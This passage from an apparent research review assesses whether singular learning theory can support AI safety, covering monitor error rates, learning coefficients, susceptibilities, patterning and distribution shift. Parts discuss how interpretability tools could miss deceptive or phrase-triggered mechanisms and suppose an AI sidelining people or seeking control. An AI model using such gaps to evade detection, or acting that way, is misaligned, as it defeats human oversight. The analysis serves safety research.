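Testing the monitor would take many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 95 per cent of cases, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.5 per cent would take about 600 harmless checkpoints without an alarm. These checkpoints should come from separate runs, because neighbouring ones resemble each other. In Howe's tests, the improved rule raised no false alarms in 33 runs, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 9 per cent per run.

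Researchers could do this with small models, since Howe ran all the experiments on one consumer graphics card. A frontier developer usually has only one full training run, and no matching run in which the dangerous ability cannot form. The error rates would therefore have to come from smaller models and different training settings, and Howe's work gives reason to doubt that they would carry over. One monitor, tuned to avoid false alarms, gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning on familiar grokking runs, but it lost this lead time when Howe changed how the networks were trained.

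## Whether internal structure can be read from loss geometry

The fifth premise is that researchers can use the geometry of a network's loss to work out what the network has learned. If a monitor detects a change in the local learning coefficient (LLC), developers cannot tell from the coefficient alone what changed in the network.

### Why one number cannot name a mechanism

Suppose a classifier sorts requests into safe and unsafe. If we swap the two labels throughout its training data and also swap the network's two outputs, the new network does the opposite of the original but has exactly the same loss geometry. We therefore can't distinguish the two networks by measuring the shape of the loss without also looking at the data.

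The coefficient also doesn't show how much a part of the network matters, because it ignores constant factors. Ji and colleagues give the example of a parameter θ, with a trained value of 1, that sets the mean of a noisy output to sθ. The excess loss is s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the coefficient is 1/2 whatever the size of s. But setting θ to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which is 0.005 if s = 0.1 and 50 if s = 10.

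### One component, or one kind of data

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) refines the local learning coefficient by varying only one component's weights while the rest of the network stays fixed, or by measuring the loss on data other than the training data. The definition and the estimator are otherwise unchanged.

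They tried this on the two-layer language model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The model has eight attention heads in each layer and no feed-forward blocks. Some heads perform induction or attend to the previous or current token. The rest mostly help predict multigrams, which are common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent.

The heads had similar coefficients early in training, but their curves then diverged. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into groups that matched the head types the researchers had assigned based on behaviour. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients carried out simple procedures such as induction or bracket matching.

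The two induction heads finished training with almost equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head and examined which of the model's predictions worsened most. As expected, these involved more punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher coefficient on code.

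Wang and colleagues also used the method to look for a mechanism that nobody had described. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, so it contained only the simpler multigrams that such a model can learn. From the third stage of training, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads fell on this text relative to ordinary text. The researchers suspected that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to passing information to the second layer. To check, they replaced the signal from these heads to one bracket-matching head with its average. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the training step they had predicted. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

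In each case the coefficient helped the researchers choose which heads to examine, but they learned what a head did by disabling it or reading the text it affected. They say they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have reason to think the estimates rank the heads correctly.

A component's coefficient also depends on which other weights are free to compensate for it, so it is not a share of the whole network's coefficient. In the earlier example with an excess loss of (u+v)², the coefficient is 1/2 for the two parameters together and 1/2 for each one when the other is fixed. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, (y + x²)², the coefficient is 1/2 when both parameters are free. When y is fixed at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and the coefficient is 1/4.

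### Susceptibilities

Refined coefficients require choosing a data set in advance, whereas susceptibilities give a separate reading for every token. The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2026) uses it to describe how a component of a network responds to a small change in the training data, such as a shift toward legal text.

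Let φ be the rise in the average loss L when only the component's weights move from their trained values. Now shift a small share h of the training distribution onto one particular token in its context, whose loss is ℓ. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by the constant nβ. A standard result in statistical physics turns this rate into a covariance:

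χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is over parameter settings sampled near the trained ones. The same samples work for every token, so there is no need to retrain the network.

Suppose the component has a single weight v with a trained value of 0. Moving v away from 0 raises the loss by 3v² on a third of tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, so the average loss rises by v². The sensitive tokens have a susceptibility of −2·Var(v²), because giving them more weight keeps v closer to zero and lowers the average of φ. The other tokens have a susceptibility of +Var(v²), because giving them more weight lets v move further from zero.

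In a network with 16 heads, each token has 16 such numbers. Baker et al. collected them in a matrix for a transformer with 3 million parameters and found that its main patterns separated the multigram heads from the induction heads. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the idea to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and reports 510 interpretable clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Half of them matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few directions.)

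Levine reports that related estimators have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They remain candidates until someone tests them. Levine warns that a probe, a simple function that reads a concept from a network's activity, may pick up something merely correlated with that concept. To show that the network uses what the probe detects, researchers have to change what it detects and check whether the network's behaviour changes. A cluster of tokens needs the same test, even if people can easily describe it and a second method also finds it.

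### Patterning

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will change a network, they can also be used to choose a change in the data that should produce a desired change in the network. This is called patterning, which Hoogland had presented as a hope in 2025. Wang and Murfet write the prediction as dμ = χ·dh, ignoring constant factors, where dh is a small change in the data, χ is the matrix of susceptibilities and dμ is the resulting change in the posterior averages. Given a desired dμ, they use the pseudo-inverse of χ to find the smallest dh that should produce it.

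The first experiment used the 3-million-parameter model, where one of the main patterns in the matrix links the induction heads to text that repeats an earlier sequence. New models were trained with the tokens most typical of this pattern counting 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss, with four models for each weight. At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models at weight 4 often had three, compared with the usual one or two. Weight 0 also changed how the heads responded to other patterns, such as numbers and word endings. The main achievement was that the calculation identified the right tokens, since training does little to teach copying when mistakes on copied text don't add to the loss.

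In the second experiment, which was a harder test, small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

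Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that affected the two solutions differently. Some of these were "almost nested" strings, which would be valid without two extra closing parentheses at the end. Adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so shift the posterior towards counting. Others were "almost equal" strings, with one pair of parentheses too many on one side, and adding more of these should have the opposite effect. Both rules reject all these strings, so adding them does not indicate which rule is right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

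| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

A network scores near 100 per cent if it checks nesting and near zero if it counts. All 100 networks trained with the "almost nested" strings learned to count. Adding these strings, on which the two rules agree, therefore changed which rule the networks learned. This is the best evidence so far that patterning can control a mechanism.

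The "almost equal" strings worked for a reason that Wang and Murfet had not predicted. They intended the strings to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but in 15 networks the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility tracks the average of the original loss, while the LLC on the new data uses the new loss. In the one-weight example, adding sensitive tokens lowers the average rise in the original loss but also makes the new loss steeper, which raises the estimated LLC.

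The experiment also required networks known to follow each rule, and the researchers used the omitted strings to identify them. A developer who suspects that a network has learned some hidden rule usually has neither a network known to follow it nor the inputs that would reveal the rule.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this bias with easy comparisons, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard comparisons, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The researchers estimated how giving extra weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the loss on each kind of comparison. They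 then reweighted the pairs to trade worse performance on the easy comparisons for better performance on the hard ones.

Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on hard comparisons and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on easy ones. When both answers had the same style, accuracy went from 70.6 to 69.1 per cent, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The same weights reduced the style bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in Llama 3.1 8B.

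One bad side effect was that accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent for safety-related prompts that a model should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the cause was training pairs in which a full answer had been preferred to a short refusal, because a correction against length would tend to work against such pairs. They found 2,112 of them and confirmed with a further experiment that this small group largely explained the drop.

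This is a useful result on a realistic model, but it does not involve reading internal structure. The quantities in μ were benchmark losses, not properties of the model's components, and the benchmark existed because people already knew about the bias. The researchers also tried several targets and strengths and chose among them using both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test.

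### An independent test on Pythia-1B

Most of these results come from the group that developed the methods. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether the geometry agrees with a mechanism they had identified by other means. They chose the bracket task from the previous section because it has a known solution, which is to keep a stack of the open brackets and close the one on top.

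Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each component's output in turn, then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered 80 per cent of its preference for the correct bracket. They used further tests to assign 26 components to five stages. The early stages encode the tokens and update the stack, later stages read off the required type of bracket and convert it into a closing bracket, and the last three blocks adjust the final prediction.

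On new strings, removing the stack representation from the model's internal signal reduced accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack representation.

The standard sampler was of little use for the comparison. Ji and colleagues wanted to measure the geometry only where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, using limits such as a change in accuracy of no more than 2 percentage points. With the usual settings, the sampler moved the weights much too far. When they pulled it back hard enough to stay within the limits, the samples reflected only the Gaussian prior and not the loss. They therefore drew small random changes to the weights directly and calculated each component's curvatures from second derivatives. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampler,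 so they may also describe networks whose predictions have changed.

At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates from a different sampler had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each of the 144 components. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues compared changes in geometry with changes in causal effect over the 154 checkpoints using partial rank correlations, which compare the order of the changes after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. They repeated the comparison with the typical component's effect in place of each component's own to find out how much of the agreement was specific to a component.

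| Measure of a component | Median correlation with changes in its own effect | With changes in the typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when its output is scaled | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The first row shows the model-wide trend described in the previous section, but it also contains some information about individual components. The correlation between total curvature and a component's own effect was positive for 97 per cent of components. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's effect with that of another component chosen at random, the correlation fell to 0.26. For 82 per cent of components, total curvature correlated more strongly with the component's own effect than with these substitutes.

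A component's curvature can also change when its own weights do not. Ji and colleagues attributed each change in total curvature to different parts of the network. On average, the component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change, later parts of the network for 44 per cent and earlier parts for 35 per cent. A rise in one head's measured curvature may therefore mean that other parts have started to use its output differently.

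The count of constrained directions is conceptually closest to the LLC and more specific to each component. But, as the previous section described, it hardly followed the growth of the 26 components in the circuit. The best measure was the curvature of the loss when a component's whole output is scaled slightly up or down. Its success is not surprising, because this scaling is close to a small version of removing the component. Calculating this curvature doesn't require a learning coefficient.

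### What curvature explains and what SLT adds

Ji and colleagues prove that ordinary curvature is enough to determine the LLC in one important case, where a component's weights can change the network's predictions in the same number of independent ways everywhere near the trained weights. The LLC is then half that number, which equals the number of directions with nonzero curvature.

SLT gives a different result where that number varies. For example, a model with output a + b − ab and trained values a = b = 1 outputs 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v². All its second derivatives are zero at the trained point, so neither parameter appears to matter when judged by curvature. The joint learning coefficient is 1/2, which correctly reflects that they matter together.

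Ji and colleagues found little sign of such effects within single components of Pythia-1B. At one typical setting, the leading correction beyond curvature was 0.032 per cent of the estimate. This correction had a correlation of 0.50 with the standard sampler's readings, but it was weakly and negatively related to a component's causal effect. So beyond curvature, the sampler mostly detected a trend across the model rather than the role of a component.

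The higher-order geometry did contain some information about pairs of components. Ji and colleagues measured how far changing one component alters the network's response to the other, beyond what the curvature captures. This measure correlated with the extra effect of removing both components together, at 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. These are weak associations from one model and one artificial task.

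For susceptibilities, SLT contributes mainly to the proofs. The covariance formula is a general result about Bayesian posteriors and does not require a singular model. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite a proof based on SLT that the estimates approach the true susceptibilities in a suitable large-sample limit. They add that the pseudo-inverse of the estimated matrix, which patterning relies on, need not approach the true pseudo-inverse. A slightly modified inverse would fix this, but they did not test whether it changes their results.

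Researchers can use these methods to find that the data constrain one component more tightly than another, that the constraint is tighter on code than on prose, or that certain training examples affect it most. These findings suggest which component to disable and on which text, but researchers still have to run that experiment to learn what the component does.

### Why finding nothing does not prove absence

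These tools could miss a deceptive mechanism if it is spread over several components that can stand in for one another. In the example with a + b − ab, each parameter has a coefficient of zero when the other is fixed, just as an unused parameter would. Something similar happens in the first layer of Pythia-1B, where removing all eight heads together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. Changes in the heads' summed curvature tracked the sum of their separate effects (correlation 0.71) but not their joint effect (0.03). The researchers knew to test those eight heads as a group. Without that knowledge, an exhaustive search of 144 components would have to cover 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

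A mechanism can also go undetected if the data rarely or never trigger it. A rarely triggered ability barely changes the LLC estimate, and one that is never triggered does not change it at all. If a network behaves badly only after a certain phrase, and that phrase is missing from the data, the weights responsible appear unused. Susceptibilities have the same limitation, because researchers can calculate them only for text they have.

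The number of heads also limits the resolution of the susceptibility matrix. With 16 heads, it can contain at most 16 independent patterns, however many tokens it covers. Two mechanisms that share the same heads and respond to the same text would appear as one. Wang and Murfet also note that some structural changes in a network lie outside all the patterns in the matrix, so no reweighting of the data in question would produce them, at least to first order.

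A search that finds no dangerous mechanism is more reassuring if it would usually find one that was there. Suppose a network has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous mechanism before the search, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 80 per cent of such mechanisms, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it detects only 20 per cent, the chance is still about 8 per cent. None of the experiments above measured the detection rate for a dangerous mechanism. Researchers could estimate it by planting mechanisms in some networks and asking another team to find them without telling it which networks have them. Even with a good detection rate, a guarantee would have to limit the effect of any mechanism the search could miss.

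## Whether a simple solution is a safe one

Suppose Watanabe's formulas hold at realistic sizes, SGD ends up where the posterior does, and researchers can measure the learning coefficient λ and infer structure from it. Training would then produce a network that balances low loss against low λ. To conclude that this network is safe, we would still need to know that low λ goes with the behaviour we want, including on inputs unlike the training data.

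### A polynomial counterexample

Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* is that a low learning coefficient (λ) need not mean a simple function. The example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. The constant term is the product of five parameters, the coefficient of x is the product of another four, and so on down to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a single parameter. The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. It fits both the constant function f(x) = 1, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x⁴. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because near it the parameters can change in more ways without changing the function. The model would then favour the more complicated function.

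The model does favour x⁴, but not because of λ. With data only at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and λ is 1/2 at every perfect solution. If the inputs vary, each coefficient contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. Only the multiplicity differs, at 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴. We can see much of the bias without any limit theorem. If we draw every parameter at random between −1 and 1, the coefficient of x⁴ exceeds 0.5 in absolute value half the time. The constant term is a product of five such numbers, and does so only about once in 1,300 draws.

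A smaller model illustrates Skalse's point using λ itself. Let f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, and let the inputs vary. If the true function is 1, the loss grows quadratically in both a and b around the solution, so λ = 1. If the true function is x⁴, a has to be near zero, where a³ is flat. The loss then grows like a⁶ in that direction, which contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2, so λ = 2/3. By Watanabe's formula, this model needs a third fewer examples to learn x⁴ than to learn the constant to the same accuracy. Changing the model to a + b³x⁴ swaps the two values of λ, although both models can represent the same functions.

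Murfet replied that λ measures how complex it is to represent a distribution with the parameters of a particular model. He contrasted this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, which hardly depends on the choice of model. λ measures how hard it is to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. One can design a model in which refinement is easy near a complicated function and hard near a simple one. Skalse answered that the example was meant to show exactly this. Vaintrob defended the result by comparing it with optics, where light takes a locally fastest path through a medium. That path need not be the simplest, but predicting it is still informative.

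The two sides disagreed less than the title of the post suggests. Skalse called the polynomial model pathological and thought that in neural networks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity. But this would be a further fact about neural networks that does not follow from Watanabe's theorems. Murfet agreed that SLT can show how large models can generalise, but not why neural networks do so on real data. He thought it at least reduced that question to why they have a low loss, a low λ and a low singular fluctuation on such data. He also said he had met people who believed SLT had settled this, and accepted that some introductions to the subject had encouraged the mistake. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested stating the gap at the outset, perhaps in a table of what people want from the theory and what it currently shows.

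Skalse's own explanation is that a neural network with random parameters is exponentially more likely to compute a function with low Kolmogorov complexity. Another commenter objected that this explains too little, because no simply defined model can give much prior weight to very complicated functions. This is true even of polynomials, which often generalise badly. The commenter wanted an explanation of why neural networks give a reasonable weight to so many of the simple functions that matter in practice.

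One argument in the same discussion does connect λ with simplicity in neural networks. If a smaller network generated the data, the model's spare units leave parameters free, which lowers λ. A low λ therefore means that a small network can compute the function. This is a reasonable notion of simplicity, but it can differ from what people consider simple. For example, a feed-forward network cannot easily express some functions that a short program computes with a loop. It could also be hard for a network to express a rule that people find simple, such as never helping with a certain task, however someone phrases the request.

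### Inputs too rare to affect the posterior

Even if λ matched human ideas of simplicity, the safe solution might not be the simplest one that fits the data. Suppose two solutions behave identically except on inputs with a total probability of 10⁻¹². On each of these inputs, the unsafe solution gives the right answer about 1/22,000 of the probability that the safe one does, so its loss is 10 nats higher (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

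After a billion samples, the expected difference in total loss is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² × 10, or 0.01 nats. A difference of 1 in λ contributes log 10⁹, or about 20.7 nats. If we ignore the bounded terms, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller λ by about a billion to one, whether or not it is the safe one.

More data helps only when the training set starts to include the rare inputs. If the safe solution's λ is higher by 1, it catches up at about 2.9 trillion samples, when the learner has seen about three of the rare inputs. If its λ is higher by 100, it catches up at about 330 trillion. A service that answered 10 billion requests a day would receive one of these inputs about every 100 days if its requests followed the training distribution. A user looking for one might find it much sooner.

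We cannot tell from the theory whether the safe or the unsafe solution has the lower λ. For the rare inputs, the safe one might need a special rule that the unsafe one lacks. Alternatively, the unsafe one might need extra machinery to recognise the inputs on which it misbehaves.

If the inputs that separate the two solutions never occur in training, no amount of training data will distinguish them. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a critical post about SLT, points out that the theory in effect treats all the parameter settings that fit the training data as one hypothesis, although some of them may generalise very differently on other inputs. The post's tentative remedy is to group settings by the internal representations they produce on the training data. This would separate two networks that reach the same answers by different routes, but not two that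 differ only in a mechanism the training data never activate.

### When deployment differs from training

Watanabe's λ/n concerns new inputs from the training distribution. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) notes that the theory behind almost all machine learning methods assumes training and test data share a distribution, although in practice they usually differ. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer to each stays the same. Under concept shift, the right answers change as well.

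The usual theorem bounds the error in deployment by the error on the training distribution plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) gives the example of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims for a bound of the same form that also allows the right answers to change.

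Suppose a model makes mistakes on 0.1 per cent of training inputs, and 5 per cent of the inputs in deployment are of a kind that never occurred in training. If the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions is 0.05, the bound allows an error rate of 5.1 per cent, which is enough for the model to fail on every input of the new kind. If a hostile user chooses the inputs, the distance can be close to 1, and the bound then allows the model to fail on almost every input.

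A different bound applies if the model can represent the true distribution and no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in training. The model's average excess loss in deployment is then at most M times its average excess loss in training. In the example with rare inputs, suppose their probability rises from 10⁻¹² in training to 10⁻³ in deployment. M is then a billion, and the unsafe solution's average excess loss rises from 10⁻¹¹ to 0.01.

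The learning coefficient does not register this change. If the relative frequencies of all inputs change by factors between two positive constants, the excess loss at every parameter setting also changes by a factor between those constants, and λ ignores constant factors. So dangerous inputs can become a billion times as common while λ stays exactly the same. (Estimates of the coefficient could still change, because samplers work at a finite scale.)

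Exact results for changed distributions exist for simpler learners. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* calculates the error, in the limit of large problems, for a model whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training fits only the output weights. Such a model cannot develop the new internal mechanisms that developmental interpretability studies. The paper also cites experiments in which performance on shifted data followed a linear trend with performance on ordinary test data. This is encouraging for natural changes, such as a new collection of photographs, but it is little evidence about inputs chosen to cause harm.

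Loss also does not measure harm. If a model gives the right answer 1/22,000 of the probability it should, its loss on that question is 10 nats higher, whether the question is about the date of a battle or the maximum dose of a drug. Even the lowest possible loss does not imply safety, because a language model that predicted human text perfectly would produce threats and scams as often as they occur in that text.

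### The case for a theory of data

*You Are What You Eat* proposes a way to address problems of this kind. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues accept that two networks can perform equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. They conclude that behavioural tests alone cannot assure safety, and that alignment requires understanding how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Some steps of this argument are weaker than others.

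Hoogland observes that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, and pairs each method with an ordinary training technique. Training a model to predict the next token of internet text gives it general abilities, while training it to predict the next token of helpful demonstrations is safety fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers to maths problems or answers that people prefer. Hoogland adds that one architecture trained on different data sets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations.

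Skalse gives more weight to the architecture, noting that fully connected and convolutional networks generalise in noticeably different ways. Skalse thinks such differences could strongly affect whether a model learns to pursue goals. For alignment, Hoogland's emphasis on data is still reasonable, because developers usually choose an architecture first and then try to align the model by adjusting its data. But developers can also make a system safer without changing what it has learned, for example by filtering its outputs or restricting its access to other systems.

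There is good evidence that data shape a network's structure. Deep linear networks learn the directions with the largest singular values first, and small language models learn pairs of tokens before longer sequences and induction. However, data alone do not determine the structure, because many parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves stress this problem, which they call underspecification. A theory of how data shape structure therefore also has to explain how the architecture, the optimiser and the starting point affect which of these settings training reaches.

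The claim that structure determines behaviour is trivially true if "structure" means all the weights, since the weights fix the output for every input. To be useful, the claim has to hold for a description short enough for people to reason about. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect many learned programs to resemble collections of partial programs and rules of thumb. A short description of such a program may leave out the rule of thumb that matters in an unusual situation.

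SLT enters the argument to explain why alignment could fail even with perfect data. Suppose that the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, but a misaligned one is simpler. Let Δℓ be the aligned solution's advantage in loss, and Δλ its disadvantage in the local learning coefficient. If the smaller terms cancel, the posterior prefers the misaligned solution as long as

n/log n < Δλ/Δℓ

With Δλ = 1,000 and Δℓ = 0.001, this holds up to about 17 million examples. The rare inputs above are a more extreme case, with Δλ = 1 and Δℓ = 10⁻¹¹.

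Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give two reasons to expect the misaligned solution to be simpler. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that works on most training examples could need fewer effective parameters. Real data also contain patterns that we may not want a model to act on. For example, a very capable AI might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor, and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them.

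Both reasons are plausible, but neither is supported by a measurement of Δλ. The experiment that the paper cites in support also shows that the simpler solution can be the one we want. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks and found that training first approached a solution that generalised to new tasks, then moved to one that had memorised the training tasks. The generalising solution had the lower estimated coefficient, so a preference for simple solutions would have favoured it.

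The argument is stronger for changes in the data after training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which researchers easily undid safety fine-tuning, which suggests that such fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly. They worry that the structures behind a model's good behaviour may be more fragile than those behind its abilities, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a good understanding of which structures survive which changes. This is a strong reason to do the research, but it does not show that SLT in particular will provide the answer.

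The conclusion that understanding is necessary is harder to defend. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error may be enough, as it has been so far for building capable models. They reply that theory tends to become essential when engineers push a technology far outside its normal conditions, as with nuclear reactors. They also consider the opposite objection, that the necessary understanding is out of reach and effort should go into guardrails and policy instead. They concede that this could be true. If it is, developers will need safety measures that work even when nobody knows what the model has learned.

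### Policies that are simple and wrong

Agents pose a further problem because their actions affect the data they learn from. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces loss with regret in the free energy formula. Its theorem requires that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from the same starting position. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the model includes an optimal policy.

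The condition can fail when rewards depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with a probability of 5 per cent. The guaranteed reward is better, since the gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. But when the gamble pays off, the episode earns 10, which is more than the best expected return of 1. Elliott and colleagues write that going much beyond deterministic environments will require new techniques.

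The theorem also needs data about the policies it compares. Reweighting episodes from an earlier policy works only if that policy had some chance of producing every episode that the new one could produce. Some policy has to take a disastrous action, if only in simulation, before anyone can learn from experience that it is disastrous. The weights can also become extreme. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 100-step episode, that episode gets a weight of about 13,800.

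Elliott and colleagues apply the formula to alignment by assuming that the optimal policy is safe and that any policy whose regret exceeds some limit is misaligned. The posterior can then put more weight on a misaligned policy than on the optimal one if the misaligned policy is simple enough. If we take the cheese-seeking agent's average coefficients at face value (126 for heading to the corner and 329 for going straight to the cheese), the posterior would still put more weight on the corner policy after a million episodes if that policy's regret were below about 0.0028. Since the reward for finding the cheese is at most 1, this is roughly the regret from missing it in 0.3 per cent of episodes.

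If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the two policies have the same regret, so further training of the same kind does not reward the agent for switching. Earlier work that Elliott and colleagues cite found that agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

They also suggest that gaining resources or control might be a simpler policy than a large set of strategies, each suited to one environment. The posterior could then concentrate on that policy even if it had some regret. This remains a conjecture, since the cheese experiment included no resources to gain.

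The comparison between a simple misaligned policy and a complex aligned one depends on an inequality that the theorem does not establish. The theorem's main condition implies that sampling noise stays under control near an optimal policy. But a misaligned policy with higher regret is at best a local minimum, and there the inequality, which is the counterpart of Watanabe's relatively finite variance, has to be checked separately.

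### What a safety theorem would have to add

A safety theorem based on singular learning theory would also need a definition of harm, a description of the deployment distribution, and a bound that holds for a known number of training examples.

An input is bad here if the network gives a harmful answer to it at least half the time. If the right answers in training are never harmful, the network's excess loss on each bad input is at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the network's average excess loss on the training distribution is also at most B, and no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, then bad inputs make up at most MB/0.69 of the inputs in deployment.

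With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, λ/n is 0.001. Using this as B and setting M to 1,000 gives a limit of about 1.4, which is uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require a B of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if λ/n were a firm bound on the error of a single trained network, which it is not, reaching that value would take about 1.4 trillion independent examples.

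Direct testing would need far fewer examples. If a developer can recognise harm and finds no harmful answers to 3 billion fresh inputs from the training distribution, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm on that distribution is at most one in a billion. With M = 1,000, the rate in deployment would be at most one in a million. This argument does not use λ or assume that the answers in the training data are harmless.

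A theory of structure would be more valuable when deployment includes inputs that never occur in training, so that no finite M exists. Testing on the training distribution gives no bound for those inputs. Someone would have to prove that every rule the network might plausibly have learned is harmless on them, or identify the rule it did learn and prove that rule harmless. Baker's proposal would compare the AI's values with those of a trusted person instead of defining harm, but someone would still have to specify the situations in which the two must agree.

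A theorem of this kind is conceivable for the networks that classified strings of parentheses, because researchers know the two main candidate rules, counting and checking the nesting, and can tell whether an answer is wrong for any string. But nobody has a complete list of the rules a large language model might have learned, or a definition of harm precise enough to apply to every input it could receive.
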